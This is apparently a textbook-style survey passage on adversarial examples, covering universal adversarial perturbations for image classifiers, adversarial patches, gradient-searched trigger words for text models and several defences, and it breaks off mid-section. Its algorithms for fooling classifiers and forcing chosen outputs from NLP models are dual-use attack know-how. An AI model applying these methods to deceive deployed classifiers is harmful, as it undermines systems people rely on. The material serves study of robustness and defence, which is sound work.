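Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation. For each class, they consider all the inputs that a network assigns to that class with probability above 0.9, including inputs that look like noise to people. If this set extends in almost every direction, any picture will be close to a member of the set, whatever the class.

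A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so the space of possible pictures has 3,072 dimensions. To sample the set for a class, Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network's probability for the class passed 0.9. They then measured how many directions the samples spread out in, using the participation ratio:

(Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ²

Here λⱼ is the variance of the samples along their j-th principal direction. If the samples vary equally in d directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is d.

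The participation ratio was about 3,060 for an ordinary network with 94.78% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy, and about 10 for real pictures of a class. A second method, which estimates dimension from the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for real pictures. The paper's opening illustration compares the network's 3,060 from the first method with the real pictures' 20 from the second. On ImageNet, the participation ratio was above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528 for an ordinary ResNet-50, and about 20 for real pictures.

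A toy model connects dimension to distance. Salvatore and colleagues replace the set for a class with a d-dimensional ellipsoid at a random place in a D-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is roughly

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by 1/6 on average after squaring. In each of the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent, the point keeps this full difference, which gives the first term. In the other d directions the ellipsoid reaches towards the point, and only the distance beyond its radius remains. With D = 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one that extends in every direction.

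The model explains why a class gets closer as the dimension increases, but not why real perturbations are so small. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a squared L2 norm of only about 3. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner needed an average L2 norm of 0.33 for a random label, which is 0.11 when squared. Real networks must therefore have a far more complex geometry than a single ellipsoid.

Salvatore and colleagues then tested two predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, with robust accuracies from zero to more than 70%. As they predicted, networks with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional sets, with a participation ratio of about 250 for the most robust. The squared distance from random noise to the set rose from near zero for the highest-dimensional sets to about 600 for the lowest-dimensional. Distances from real pictures followed the same pattern. Most samples still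 looked like noise, but some from the more robust networks looked like a horse, a dog or a deer. The examples Salvatore and colleagues point out came from classes with participation ratios between 80 and 307.

Salvatore and colleagues found no highly robust network with a participation ratio near 3,072. Such a network would have contradicted the theory by showing that low dimension is not necessary for robustness. But the link is loose at moderate levels of robustness. One network had a robust accuracy of 43.21% with a participation ratio of 3,016 for frogs and 1,397 even for dogs, its lowest class.

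The correlation cannot show that high dimension causes the weakness. Adversarial training pushes the boundaries of each class away from pictures of other classes, and this could reduce the dimension as a side effect. None of the networks had been trained specifically to have low-dimensional sets. A more direct test would be to train networks that way without adversarial examples and then measure their robust accuracy.

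The measurement method may also strengthen the correlation. Robust networks typically give correctly classified test pictures a probability of only 60% to 70%, while ordinary networks often give 95% or more, so a threshold of 0.9 selects more extreme inputs for the robust networks. The samples also begin as random noise, which varies in all 3,072 directions. If a tiny change to the noise raises a network's probability to 0.9, the samples are still almost pure noise and their participation ratio is close to the maximum. Dimension and distance are therefore not measured independently, and they would be somewhat correlated even if dimension played no causal role.

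## One perturbation for many images, 2016

The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for each picture. In October 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed that a single faint pattern, computed in advance, can change the label a network gives to most pictures. To attack a new picture, the attacker only has to add the pattern to it, without computing a gradient, running a search or accessing the network again.

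### Two conditions and an algorithm

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues write the universal perturbation as v and the budget as ξ, and require ‖v‖ ≤ ξ and a fooling rate of at least 1 − δ. Here δ is the largest share of images that may keep their original label, not a perturbation. With δ = 0.2, v has to change at least 80% of labels.

The algorithm builds v from a set of sample pictures, starting from v = 0:

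1. Add v to the next picture. If this already changes its label, move on to the following picture.
2. Otherwise, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra step, measured by the L2 norm, that takes the perturbed picture across a decision boundary.
3. Add this step to v.
4. If v is now over budget, replace it with the closest perturbation within the budget. With an L∞ budget, this means cutting every entry beyond ±ξ back to ±ξ. With an L2 budget, it means shrinking the whole pattern.
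5. After the last picture, measure the fooling rate on the whole set. If it is below the target, go through the set again.

An update that changes one picture's label can restore the original label of another. The projection in step 4 can also restore original labels. The algorithm therefore usually needs several passes. It accepts any universal perturbation that stays within the budget and reaches the target, rather than looking for the smallest.

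### Three updates in the 100-pixel classifier

The 100-pixel classifier gives the three pictures logits of (3, 1.5, 0), (3.75, 0.75, 2) and (1.75, 2.75, 0.5) for classes A, B and C, so it labels them A, A and B. Suppose the attacker wants to fool all three with an L∞ budget of 0.065, slightly more than the 0.06 needed. As in DeepFool, each step goes 2% past the boundary.

| Picture used for the update | v after the update | Labels of the three pictures |
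|---|---|---|
| First | −0.0153s | B, A, B |
| Second | −0.0253s + 0.0100t | B, C, B |
| Third | 0.0107s + 0.0100t | A, A, A |

The first update is the step towards B that DeepFool finds for the first picture alone. It also lowers A's logit on the second picture, whose logits become about (2.99, 1.52, 2). C is now closer than B, at an L2 distance of 0.139 compared with 0.147, so the second update moves towards C.

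Both updates make the third picture harder to misclassify, because they increase B's lead over A from 1 to about 3.5. The third update has to reverse that lead, and it pushes so far towards A that the first two pictures regain their original labels, so the pass ends with a fooling rate of one third.

If the algorithm always takes the pictures in this order, it never fools all three. The updates for the first and third pictures keep moving v in opposite directions, and every pass ends with only the third picture fooled. In the reverse order, the algorithm succeeds after eight updates over three passes. The resulting v is about −0.0073s + 0.0529t, which changes no pixel by more than 0.0602 and gives all three pictures the label C. The algorithm has no target label, but its steps towards A or B largely cancel out, while its steps towards C add up.

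Projection can also undo a success. With a budget of 0.05, it would have cut back the last of the eight updates, and the first picture would have kept the label A. *Combining Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Kühne and Tödtli, 2020) shuffles the pictures after every pass, which can break a cycle like the one above.

### Fooling rates on ImageNet

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested the algorithm on six ImageNet networks. They built each perturbation from 10,000 training pictures, about ten per class, and measured its fooling rate on 50,000 pictures that the algorithm had not used. The L∞ budget was 10 on the 0 to 255 scale, 2.5 times the budget in RobustBench's main ImageNet ranking. Fooling rates ranged from 77.8% on VGG-19 to 93.7% on VGG-F, a smaller and faster network.

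They also tried an L2 budget of 2,000 on the same scale, about 4% of the norm of an average picture. Spread evenly over a picture's roughly 150,000 values, this would change each by about five brightness steps. The fooling rates ranged from 82.0% on GoogLeNet to 90.3% on VGG-16. Under both norms, the rates on new pictures were within 2.5 percentage points of those on the pictures used to build the perturbation, so the perturbation had not merely been overfitted to those pictures.

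A perturbation computed from only 500 pictures, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 classes, still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the 50,000 new pictures used for testing.

A universal perturbation has to be much larger than one made for a single picture, but it can be much smaller than random noise with a similar effect. On CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet, a universal perturbation with an L2 norm of 2,000 fooled the network on 85% of pictures, while random noise of the same norm fooled it on only 10%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that random noise would need a norm of about 20,000, ten times as large, to change the label of most pictures. They get this estimate by multiplying the norm of the smallest individual perturbation by about 390, the square root of the number of values in the picture. This implies that the smallest perturbation for a typical picture has a norm of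 about 50, a fortieth of the universal perturbation's norm.

A network can have many universal perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the sample in five different ways and got five perturbations for GoogLeNet. The patterns look similar, but the normalised inner product of any two was at most 0.1. This measure is 1 for patterns that point in the same direction and 0 for patterns at right angles, so the five were nearly at right angles to one another. A defender who learned to recognise one of them could still miss the others.

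### Transfer to other networks

An attacker may not have access to the victim network, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tested each perturbation on the other five networks. The table gives fooling rates in percent for the L∞ budget of 10. Rows give the network used to compute the perturbation, and columns give the network it was tested on.

| | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | VGG-F | CaffeNet |
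|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 78.9 | 45.5 | 39.2 | 39.8 | 46.2 | 43.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 50.5 | 84.0 | 47.0 | 45.5 | 46.3 | 46.3 |
| VGG-16 | 56.5 | 63.4 | 78.3 | 73.1 | 63.4 | 55.8 |
| VGG-19 | 53.6 | 58.0 | 73.5 | 77.8 | 64.0 | 57.2 |
| VGG-F | 48.4 | 47.4 | 42.1 | 42.1 | 93.7 | 71.8 |
| CaffeNet | 47.7 | 48.0 | 39.9 | 39.9 | 74.0 | 93.3 |

A perturbation computed for one network changed at least 39% of the labels on every other network tested. Transfer was strongest between similar networks, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19. The perturbation from VGG-16 transferred best on average and changed more than 55% of the labels on every other network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call such perturbations "doubly universal" because they work on new pictures and on new networks. These percentages count any change of label, which transfers much more easily than a change to a chosen label.

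Kühne and Tödtli repeated the experiment on five of the networks and mostly got lower fooling rates. Their perturbations fooled VGG-16 on 59% of pictures, compared with 78% in the original study, VGG-19 on 54% instead of 78%, and ResNet-152 on 73% instead of 84%. Only GoogLeNet was easier to fool, at 82% instead of 79%. Many of the transfer rates fell further. The perturbation from GoogLeNet fooled VGG-16 on only 16% of pictures, instead of 39%.

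Some of the difference may come from settings that the original paper left out, such as which trained copies of the networks it used. Kühne and Tödtli also had to choose their own stopping point. They lacked the resources to check the boundaries with all 1,000 classes at each step, though checking more classes usually raised the fooling rate. Their results still confirm that universal perturbations exist and partly transfer, but the fooling rates depend heavily on how the attacker runs the algorithm.

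They also built a single perturbation by alternating between GoogLeNet and VGG-16 from one picture to the next. It fooled GoogLeNet on 67% of pictures, VGG-16 on 61%, and ResNet-152, which was not used to build it, on 41%. A perturbation built on VGG-16 alone fooled the same three networks on 60%, 59% and 38% of pictures, respectively.

In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations: A Review* (2025), Senih Avdovic and Stefan Ulbrich of the Technical University of Darmstadt ran the algorithm on four recent, compact networks that the original study had not used. It produced effective perturbations for all four when given enough training pictures.

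### Dominant labels

The perturbation gives most pictures one of a few dominant labels, although the algorithm doesn't aim for any particular label. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues mapped this pattern for GoogLeNet by drawing an arrow from one class to another whenever the perturbation moved most pictures of the first class to the second. The arrows formed separate clusters, and within each cluster nearly all pointed to a single label. The researchers suggested that the dominant labels take up large regions of the space of possible pictures.

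In *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020) measured how much the 2016 attack reduced the variety of predicted labels. Under the attack, the labels GoogLeNet gave to all 50,000 test pictures covered only 17% of the classes.

A later universal attack, *FG-UAP* (Ye, Cheng and Huang, 2022), also did not aim for any particular label, but its results were even more concentrated on a few labels. VGG-16 labeled 93.3% of the perturbed pictures as brain coral, which was also the most common label on VGG-19 and GoogLeNet. Errors on other networks were more spread out. The most common label covered 51.2% of pictures on ResNet-50 and 35.2% on AlexNet, although the top five covered 91.6% and 60.6%. On all nine networks tested, the most common label was the one the network gave to the perturbation alone.

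Dominant labels also appear outside image classification. In *Analysis of Dominant Classes in Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Vadillo, Santana and Lozano attacked a network that sorts one-second recordings into 12 classes, such as "left", "up" and "stop". They used a version of the 2016 algorithm that keeps a step only if it raises the fooling rate. In nine of ten runs, most of the errors went to "left", "unknown" or both.

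They then stopped the algorithm from moving towards "left", and "unknown" became the main wrong label in nine of ten runs. When they ruled out both, the main wrong label was "up" in seven runs, "right" in two and "go" in one. The network therefore had several possible dominant labels.

A dominant label also limits the fooling rate. Recordings that already have this label usually keep it, because the perturbation makes the network more confident in it. In most of the runs by Vadillo and colleagues, the fooling rate for recordings in the dominant class was close to zero.

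### An attempted repair

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried to protect VGG-F by training it on perturbed pictures. They computed ten universal perturbations, then trained the network for five more passes through the training set. In each pass, they left each picture unchanged with probability one half and otherwise added one of the ten perturbations. They scaled the perturbation for each picture to the smallest multiple that fooled the network, because this led to less overfitting than adding it at full strength. They then computed a new universal perturbation for the retrained network, so the test did not reuse a pattern from training.

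The fooling rate fell from 93.7% to 76.2%, and the error rate on clean pictures rose slightly. After a second round, with ten new perturbations computed for the retrained network, the fooling rate was 80.0%. In their 2017 conference poster, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report 79% after a third round, which they attribute to the variety of universal perturbations. The network could learn to withstand the ten patterns in each round, but the algorithm could still find others.

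### What the fooling rate leaves out

The fooling rate counts every changed label, so a change from one wrong label to another counts as a success, and so does a change from a wrong label to the right one. The networks in the 2016 study made many mistakes on clean pictures. The *Pretrained models* page of the MatConvNet software library gives error rates of 41.1% for VGG-F, 28.5% for VGG-16 and 23.0% for ResNet-152. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues may not have attacked these exact copies, but the rates show roughly how many labels were already wrong.

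The fooling rate is not the share of new errors an attack causes, because it also counts changes to labels that were already wrong. On VGG-F, about 59 of every 100 pictures had the right label before the attack, and the perturbation changed nearly 94 labels. At least 35 of the changed labels were therefore already wrong, so the attack caused at most 59 new errors. It was still very effective. Only about six pictures kept their label, so it must have fooled the network on at least 53 of the 59 pictures it had classified correctly, or 89%. The same calculation gives at least 70% for VGG-16 and at least two thirds for each of the six networks.

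The fooling rate also does not depend on which wrong label the picture receives. Mopuri and colleagues point out that confusing two breeds of dog may do little harm, whereas failing to recognise a stop sign could be dangerous. They tested several attacks on 10,000 correctly classified pictures and recorded how far the original label fell in the network's ranking. DeepFool usually swapped the first and second labels, and never pushed the original below third place. The 2016 universal attack often pushed it much further down. The universal attack scored 0.28 to 0.40 across four networks on a measure combining results for ranks 1 to 100, compared with 0.02 for DeepFool.

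Mopuri and colleagues also measured how far apart the old and new labels were in meaning, using a database that groups words by concept. The universal attacks consistently caused more serious confusions than DeepFool, because the dominant labels often had nothing to do with the picture. The fooling rate does not reflect this difference, since it counts all fooled pictures equally.

An average fooling rate can also hide large differences between classes. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) reports an average of 46% for a different universal attack on VGG-16. The rate was below 20% for 77 of the 1,000 classes and above 80% for 37.

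## Why universal perturbations exist and how they were extended, 2017 to 2025

The 2016 algorithm found universal perturbations by adding up steps, picture by picture, until enough labels changed, but this left open why one pattern can push pictures of dogs, buses and mushrooms across their decision boundaries. Researchers have since offered two kinds of explanation, one based on the shape of the boundaries and the other on the features in the pattern.

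### Normals that share a subspace

The shortest step from a picture to the nearest boundary is in a direction perpendicular to that boundary, called the normal. If the normals at different pictures pointed in unrelated directions, a step that worked for one picture would do little for the others. In their 2016 paper, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues collected the normals at many pictures for CaffeNet and computed their singular values, which measure how much the normals lie along each of a series of perpendicular directions. The singular values fell quickly, whereas those of random directions fell slowly, so the normals lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the space of pictures.

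A random vector from the subspace of the first 100 directions, with an L2 norm of 2,000, fooled the network on nearly 38% of new pictures. Ordinary random noise of that norm fooled it on 10%, and the universal perturbation fooled it on 85%, so the shared subspace accounts for only part of the effect.

In the 100-pixel classifier, every normal is a multiple of s, s − t or s + t, so all the normals lie in one plane. For any linear classifier with L classes, the normals span at most L − 1 dimensions. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, proved what follows from such an arrangement. Suppose that every picture is one unit from its nearest boundary, that the boundaries near the pictures are flat, and that the normals lie in m dimensions. Then some vector with a norm of at most

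√(em) / q

changes the label of all but a share q of the pictures, provided the attacker may either add it or subtract it. Here e is about 2.718.

For deep networks, m is typically larger than the number of classes. With m = 1,000 and q = 0.2, the formula gives about 260 units. The universal perturbation for CaffeNet was only about 40 times as long as the smallest perturbation for a typical picture. The figures don't conflict, because the formula gives an upper limit, but flat boundaries cannot explain why such small universal perturbations exist.

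### Boundaries that bend the same way

Curvature is the missing element. If a picture is one unit from a flat boundary, moving it parallel to the boundary never takes it across. If the boundary instead bends around the picture like a circle of radius R, the same sideways move crosses it after √(2R − 1) units. Even with a gentle bend of R = 800, the picture crosses after about 40 units.

If the boundaries near most pictures bend inwards along the same directions, a single sideways move can take most pictures across. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proved that when the curvature is at least κ along nearly all directions in an m-dimensional subspace, a universal perturbation exists with a norm of at most

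√(2 ln(2/q) / m) / κ + 1/√κ

The limit shrinks as the curvature grows, and the normals no longer need to be similar.

To test this on a LeNet network trained on CIFAR-10, they averaged the second derivatives of the boundary near 100 pictures and kept the directions with the greatest average curvature. Random vectors from this subspace fooled the network on nearly 85% of new pictures. Their norm was one fifth of what ordinary random noise needs to fool the network on most pictures. The 2016 algorithm did about as well but needed at least 2,000 pictures. Random vectors from the subspace of normals did worse.

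The result also explains why the 2016 attempt to retrain a network on universal perturbations failed, since the attacker can use many other directions in the subspace. The subspaces of two different CIFAR-10 networks also shared some directions, which would explain why perturbations transfer between networks. The evidence for ImageNet networks is thinner and consists mainly of cross-sections of the decision boundary, which curve strongly along universal perturbations and are nearly flat along random directions.

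### The pattern as a feature and the picture as noise

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, studied the perturbation itself instead of the decision boundary. They ran a network on the image alone, the perturbation alone and their sum, and recorded all 1,000 logits each time. They then measured how closely the logits of the sum correlated with those of each part.

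They first checked the measure on 1,000 pairs of photographs added together. In 445 pairs, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs. The correlation correctly identified that photograph in 96% of these cases.

When a universal perturbation was aimed at the label "sea lion", the perturbed picture's logits followed the perturbation's and had almost no correlation with the original picture's. Ordinary noise, by contrast, leaves the picture's logits largely intact. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a universal perturbation contains the features of a class and that the picture acts as noise against it. Universal perturbations without a chosen target dominated the picture less strongly. Perturbations made for a single picture resembled noise on their own and produced the wrong label only when combined with that picture.

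Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, found similar signs on a ten-class version of ImageNet. When they magnified their targeted universal perturbations, they could see dog and cat heads, birds, mushrooms and the outlines of cars. They tested random 80 × 80 patches of the perturbations separately, and the patches that most often produced the target label also looked most like the target. Universal perturbations still worked to some extent when shifted sideways or up, but the success rate of perturbations made for single pictures fell to the 10% expected by chance after a shift of more than eight pixels.

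However, the features that people can recognise are not necessarily the most useful for classification. Park and colleagues repeated the experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on perturbed pictures relabelled with the target class. A network trained this way classified 74.5% of unaltered test pictures correctly when each perturbation was made for a single picture, 34.3% when each had to work on 16 pictures, and 23.2% when the perturbations were universal. A pattern that must work on many pictures seems to keep a few robust cues and lose many of the subtle ones that help a network generalise.

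### Where the two explanations differ

On the geometric account, the decision boundary bends around a picture on both sides, so subtracting a universal perturbation should work about as well as adding it. The feature account gives no reason to expect this, since subtracting a sea lion pattern does not add the features of a sea lion. The LeNet experiment supports the geometric account on this point. A random draw from the curved subspace is as likely to give −v as v, so a fooling rate near 85% means that both signs must usually work.

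The feature account makes a stronger prediction about labels than curvature does, because curvature shows that a boundary is close but not which class lies beyond it. If the pattern carries the features of a class, most perturbed pictures should get the label that the network gives to the pattern alone. Ye and colleagues found this on all nine networks they tested.

The accounts also differ on which pictures the attacker needs. In the curvature account, the attacker has to measure curvature near the pictures under attack. In the feature account, pictures are only noise, so almost any collection should work as a background. Zhang and colleagues computed targeted perturbations for GoogLeNet and tested them on ImageNet pictures. The targeted success rate averaged 59.9% when they used ImageNet's own training pictures as the background, and 59.8%, 58.9% and 60.0% when they used three unrelated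 collections of photographs. This supports the feature account, though not decisively. Plain white images and random noise worked less well, so the background apparently has to resemble real photographs.

Both explanations may describe the same directions. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2018 study by Jetley and colleagues, which found that a network's predictive power and its vulnerability are closely linked. If boundaries curve along the same directions that the network uses to recognise classes, a random step along those directions would add or remove class features.

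### Training one perturbation on batches of pictures

The 2016 algorithm runs DeepFool on one picture at a time, which is slow. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, instead trained the perturbation much as one trains a network. For each batch of pictures, they averaged the gradient of the loss, moved the perturbation in the direction that raises the loss, and clipped it to stay within the budget.

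The usual loss causes a problem here because it has no upper limit. A picture whose true label falls to a probability of 10⁻¹³ adds about 30 to the total, as much as ten pictures at a probability of 0.05. The attack could therefore raise the average by making the network extremely wrong about a few pictures. Shafahi and colleagues capped each picture's loss at a constant β:

maximise over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε the average of min(J(x + δ, y), β)

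With β = 9, the attacker gains nothing more from a picture once the probability of its true label falls below about 0.01%.

They compared this method with the 2016 algorithm on the same 5,000 ImageNet pictures, with ten passes and an L∞ budget of 10/255. GoogLeNet's accuracy on new pictures fell from 69.7% to 19.8% with the new method and to 40.7% with the old one. The new method took 482 seconds and the old one 9,856. On VGG-16, accuracy fell from 70.9% to 22.5% with the new method and to 36.0% with the old one.

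Other researchers trained generators, networks that turn random numbers into perturbations. NAG (2018) trains its generator both to lower the target network's confidence in its original labels and to produce perturbations that differ from one another. Generators improved on the 2016 results, but the attacker has to train an extra network, and direct gradient training later did better without one.

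*Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains the perturbation on cases that are harder to attack. For each batch, the method first adjusts the parameters slightly so that the network classifies the pictures more confidently, then adjusts the pictures for the same purpose, and then updates the perturbation to raise the loss. The allowed adjustments start small and grow over 20 passes. The attacker uses the final perturbation on ordinary pictures and the original network.

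The table gives fooling rates in percent on ImageNet for an L∞ budget of 10/255, when the attacker has the network's parameters.

| Method | Pictures used | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool steps, 2016 | ImageNet | 78.9 | 78.3 | 77.8 | 84.0 |
| NAG generator, 2018 | ImageNet | 90.4 | 77.6 | 83.8 | 87.2 |
| Batch gradients, 2020 | ImageNet | 88.9 | 94.3 | 95.0 | 90.1 |
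| Adjusted network and pictures, 2025 | ImageNet | 93.3 | 98.4 | 97.8 | 92.9 |
| Fast Feature Fool, 2017 | None | 56.4 | 47.1 | 43.6 | – |
| GD-UAP, 2018 | None | 71.4 | 63.1 | 64.7 | 37.3 |
| Class impressions, 2018 | Synthetic | 75.3 | 71.6 | 72.8 | 60.7 |
| Batch gradients, 2020 | Unrelated photographs | 76.8 | 92.2 | 91.6 | 79.9 |

With 10,000 training pictures, attacks on these old networks have little room to improve. The 2025 method averaged 95.9% over five of them, compared with 95.0% for the best earlier method. With only 500 pictures, Zhang and colleagues report a larger average improvement of 12.1%.

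### Attacks without the training data

An attacker often has a network but not the pictures it was trained on. Fast Feature Fool, the earliest method for this situation, uses no pictures. It searches for a pattern that makes the units in every layer respond as strongly as possible, on the theory that this obscures the useful signals. GD-UAP extends the idea.

Another method creates substitute pictures by starting from random noise and changing the pixels until the network confidently assigns each picture to a class. It then uses these "class impressions" to train a generator.

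The unrelated photographs in the last row of the table worked even better. Zhang and colleagues used COCO, a collection made for training object detectors, and aimed each perturbation at a single label. The row shows their average result over eight target labels, with any change of label counted as a success. On three of the four networks, the attack was far stronger than any earlier method that worked without the original training data. An attacker who cannot get the training pictures therefore loses little by using other photographs.

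### Choosing the label for every picture

A targeted universal perturbation must make the model give most pictures the same chosen label c. Zhang and colleagues started from a loss much like Carlini and Wagner's, which stops falling once the target leads every other class by a set margin, but they passed the gradient only through the target's logit. Each step is therefore meant to strengthen the target without also pushing down whichever class currently competes with it. The other logits only determine when a picture stops contributing to the update, which keeps the attack from using its budget on pictures that already have the chosen label by a wide margin.

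One perturbation, made using COCO photographs and a budget of 10/255, caused VGG-16 to label 82.9% of ImageNet test pictures "sea lion". The rate was 75.6% on VGG-19, 70.2% on ResNet-152 and 62.1% on GoogLeNet. The same VGG-16 perturbation changed the label in some way on 93.6% of pictures.

The chosen label rarely transferred to other networks. Perturbations made on VGG-19 caused VGG-16 to output "sea lion" for 44.5% of pictures, and those made on VGG-16 did the same to VGG-19 for 13.7%, but no other pair of different networks exceeded 1.7%. The same perturbations still changed 35% to 83% of labels on the other networks. Park and colleagues also found that targeted universal perturbations transferred less well than targeted perturbations made for single pictures, even between two copies of the same network trained from different starting points.

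### Attacks that see only labels

*Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) built a universal perturbation without gradients or scores. In each round, the attack selects a diagonal stripe of pixels in one colour channel. It tests both adding and subtracting a small step along the stripe, checking the network's labels for the sample pictures each time. It keeps the version that changes more labels, then rescales the pattern to the budget. The attack also carries over some of its previous movement, so later steps are less likely to cancel earlier ones.

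With 500 pictures, the attack fooled VGG-16 on 77.4% of new ImageNet pictures that the network had classified correctly. The 2016 algorithm reached 57.8% with the same number of pictures, even though it used the network's parameters. On ResNet-50, which neither attack had used, the rates were 43.1% and 28.3%. The perturbations had an L2 norm of about 3,900 on the 0 to 255 scale, nearly twice the L2 budget of the 2016 study. Spread evenly, that would change each color value by about ten brightness steps, but individual values could change by more.

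Preparing the perturbation takes a million queries, with two tries per picture on 500 pictures over 1,000 rounds. After that, the attacker needs no more queries. Wu and colleagues also attacked a digit classifier running as an online service, the example model from a Microsoft Azure tutorial, and changed 83.1% of its labels.

### A printed patch

All these perturbations are faint and cover the whole picture. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) instead confined the changes to a small area and let the pixels there change by any amount. The result is a colourful sticker that an attacker can print and place in a scene. The patch is universal because it does not depend on what else is in view, and targeted because it is designed to produce a label the attacker chose.

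To compute the patch p, they pasted it onto many training pictures at random positions, sizes and angles, and adjusted its colours to raise the target's expected log-probability:

maximise over p the average of log P(c | picture with p pasted in)

The average is taken over pictures, positions and transformations, as in the method that produced the turtle a classifier labelled "rifle". The patch was also trained on several ImageNet networks at once so that it would work on more than one.

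In their best-known demonstration, VGG-16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With a "toaster" patch next to the banana, the network labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. A person can see the patch easily but may take it for decoration. The banana is still in full view, so the patch doesn't work simply by hiding it. A fair objection is that a scene with a toaster-like sticker has no single correct label. An ImageNet classifier must choose one label for the whole scene, and a bright patch can determine that label without changing how the network responds to the banana.

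### Trigger words for text

Attacking a text classifier requires a different kind of perturbation, because words are discrete and can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixel values can. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for a short sequence of words that produces a chosen output when added to any input.

A language model represents each word by a list of numbers called an embedding. The search starts with a filler such as "the the the" and computes the gradient of the loss for the target output with respect to the trigger's embeddings, averaged over a batch of texts. For each position it looks for the word whose embedding e′ makes

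(e′ − e) · ∇L

as low as possible, where e is the current word's embedding and ∇L is the gradient. This estimates how much the swap would lower the loss. The search tries the best candidates on the batch, keeps the ones that work and repeats.

They tested the method on classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another. When the second sentence did follow, adding a single word could cut accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55%. Effective words such as "nobody" appear in the training data mostly in sentences that contradict their partner, so the classifiers had learned to treat them as evidence of contradiction. The triggers also worked on models that the search had not used. Longer triggers made a question-answering model reply to 72% of "why" questions with a phrase the attackers had chosen.

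These triggers are only partly comparable to image perturbations, because a reader can see the added word, and a word like "nobody" can change the meaning of a sentence, so some of the new answers may be defensible. The triggers still fit the feature account well, since a single strong cue for one class outweighs the rest of the input.

### Cleaning the input

Akhtar, Liu and Mian (2017), in *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, presented the first defence designed for universal perturbations. They left the classifier unchanged and placed a small network, the rectifier, in front of it. They trained the rectifier to alter perturbed pictures so that the classifier gives them their original labels. A separate detector uses what the rectifier removed to select whether the classifier receives the cleaned picture or the picture as it was received.

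They trained on 20 real universal perturbations of each type and 230 synthetic ones, made by combining the real ones at random. In the tests, half the pictures carried one of five new perturbations and the other half were clean. GoogLeNet kept up to 97.5% of its normal accuracy across all the pictures, which means about 95% on the perturbed ones.

The attacker in these tests did not know about the rectifier, so the high score measures protection only against attackers who don't take the defence into account. In a footnote, Akhtar and colleagues concede that the combined network may be open to stronger attacks if the rectifier is not secret, because an attacker could then compute gradients through both parts. But they expect the detector to catch stronger perturbations more easily. Shafahi and colleagues note that attackers who knew about similar cleaning defences against image-specific perturbations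 had broken them easily.

### Does image-specific training also stop universal attacks?

Adversarial training does not depend on secrecy, but it usually prepares a network for perturbations made for single pictures. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, proved that this also limits universal attacks. An attacker who may choose a separate perturbation for each picture is free to choose the same one every time. The worst universal perturbation therefore cannot do more damage than the worst separate perturbations within the same budget:

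maximum over δ of the average loss ≤ average of the maximum loss over δ for each picture

Likewise, if a network truly classifies 60% of pictures correctly under every allowed perturbation, no allowed universal perturbation can push its accuracy below 60%. Measured robust accuracy gives a weaker assurance because it is only an upper bound on the true figure.

In practice, the protection can be much better than this minimum. Shafahi and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 networks with universal perturbations at a budget of 8/255. The table gives the networks' accuracy in percent.

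| Training | Clean pictures | Universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 9.2 |
| On one-step examples for single pictures | 91.4 | 51.0 |
| On PGD examples for single pictures | 87.3 | 86.1 |
| On one universal perturbation, updated throughout | 93.5 | 91.8 |

At this budget, Madry and colleagues had measured only 45.8% accuracy for a PGD-trained network when the attacker computed a separate perturbation for each picture. The universal attack lowered the accuracy of the PGD-trained network in the table by about one point.

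Mummadi and colleagues suggest that a universal perturbation has few ways to fool a network that resists added patterns, because adding a pattern is all it can do. A perturbation made for one picture can both add features of a wrong class and erase features of the right one, such as the edges of a window. A universal perturbation can't erase these features because their positions aren't known in advance.

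However, the guarantee depends on the budget. Universal attacks on ImageNet typically use 10/255, while RobustBench's main ranking tests robustness at 4/255. A network that is robust at 4/255 may be more resistant at 10/255 than an ordinary one, but the proof does not cover that budget. Robustness to small changes across the whole picture also does not guarantee robustness to a printed patch, which changes a few pixels by a lot.

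### Training against universal perturbations

Protection against single-picture attacks takes more computation than a defender needs if universal attacks are the only concern, and it costs more clean accuracy. The last row of the table shows the alternative, which Shafahi and colleagues call universal adversarial training:

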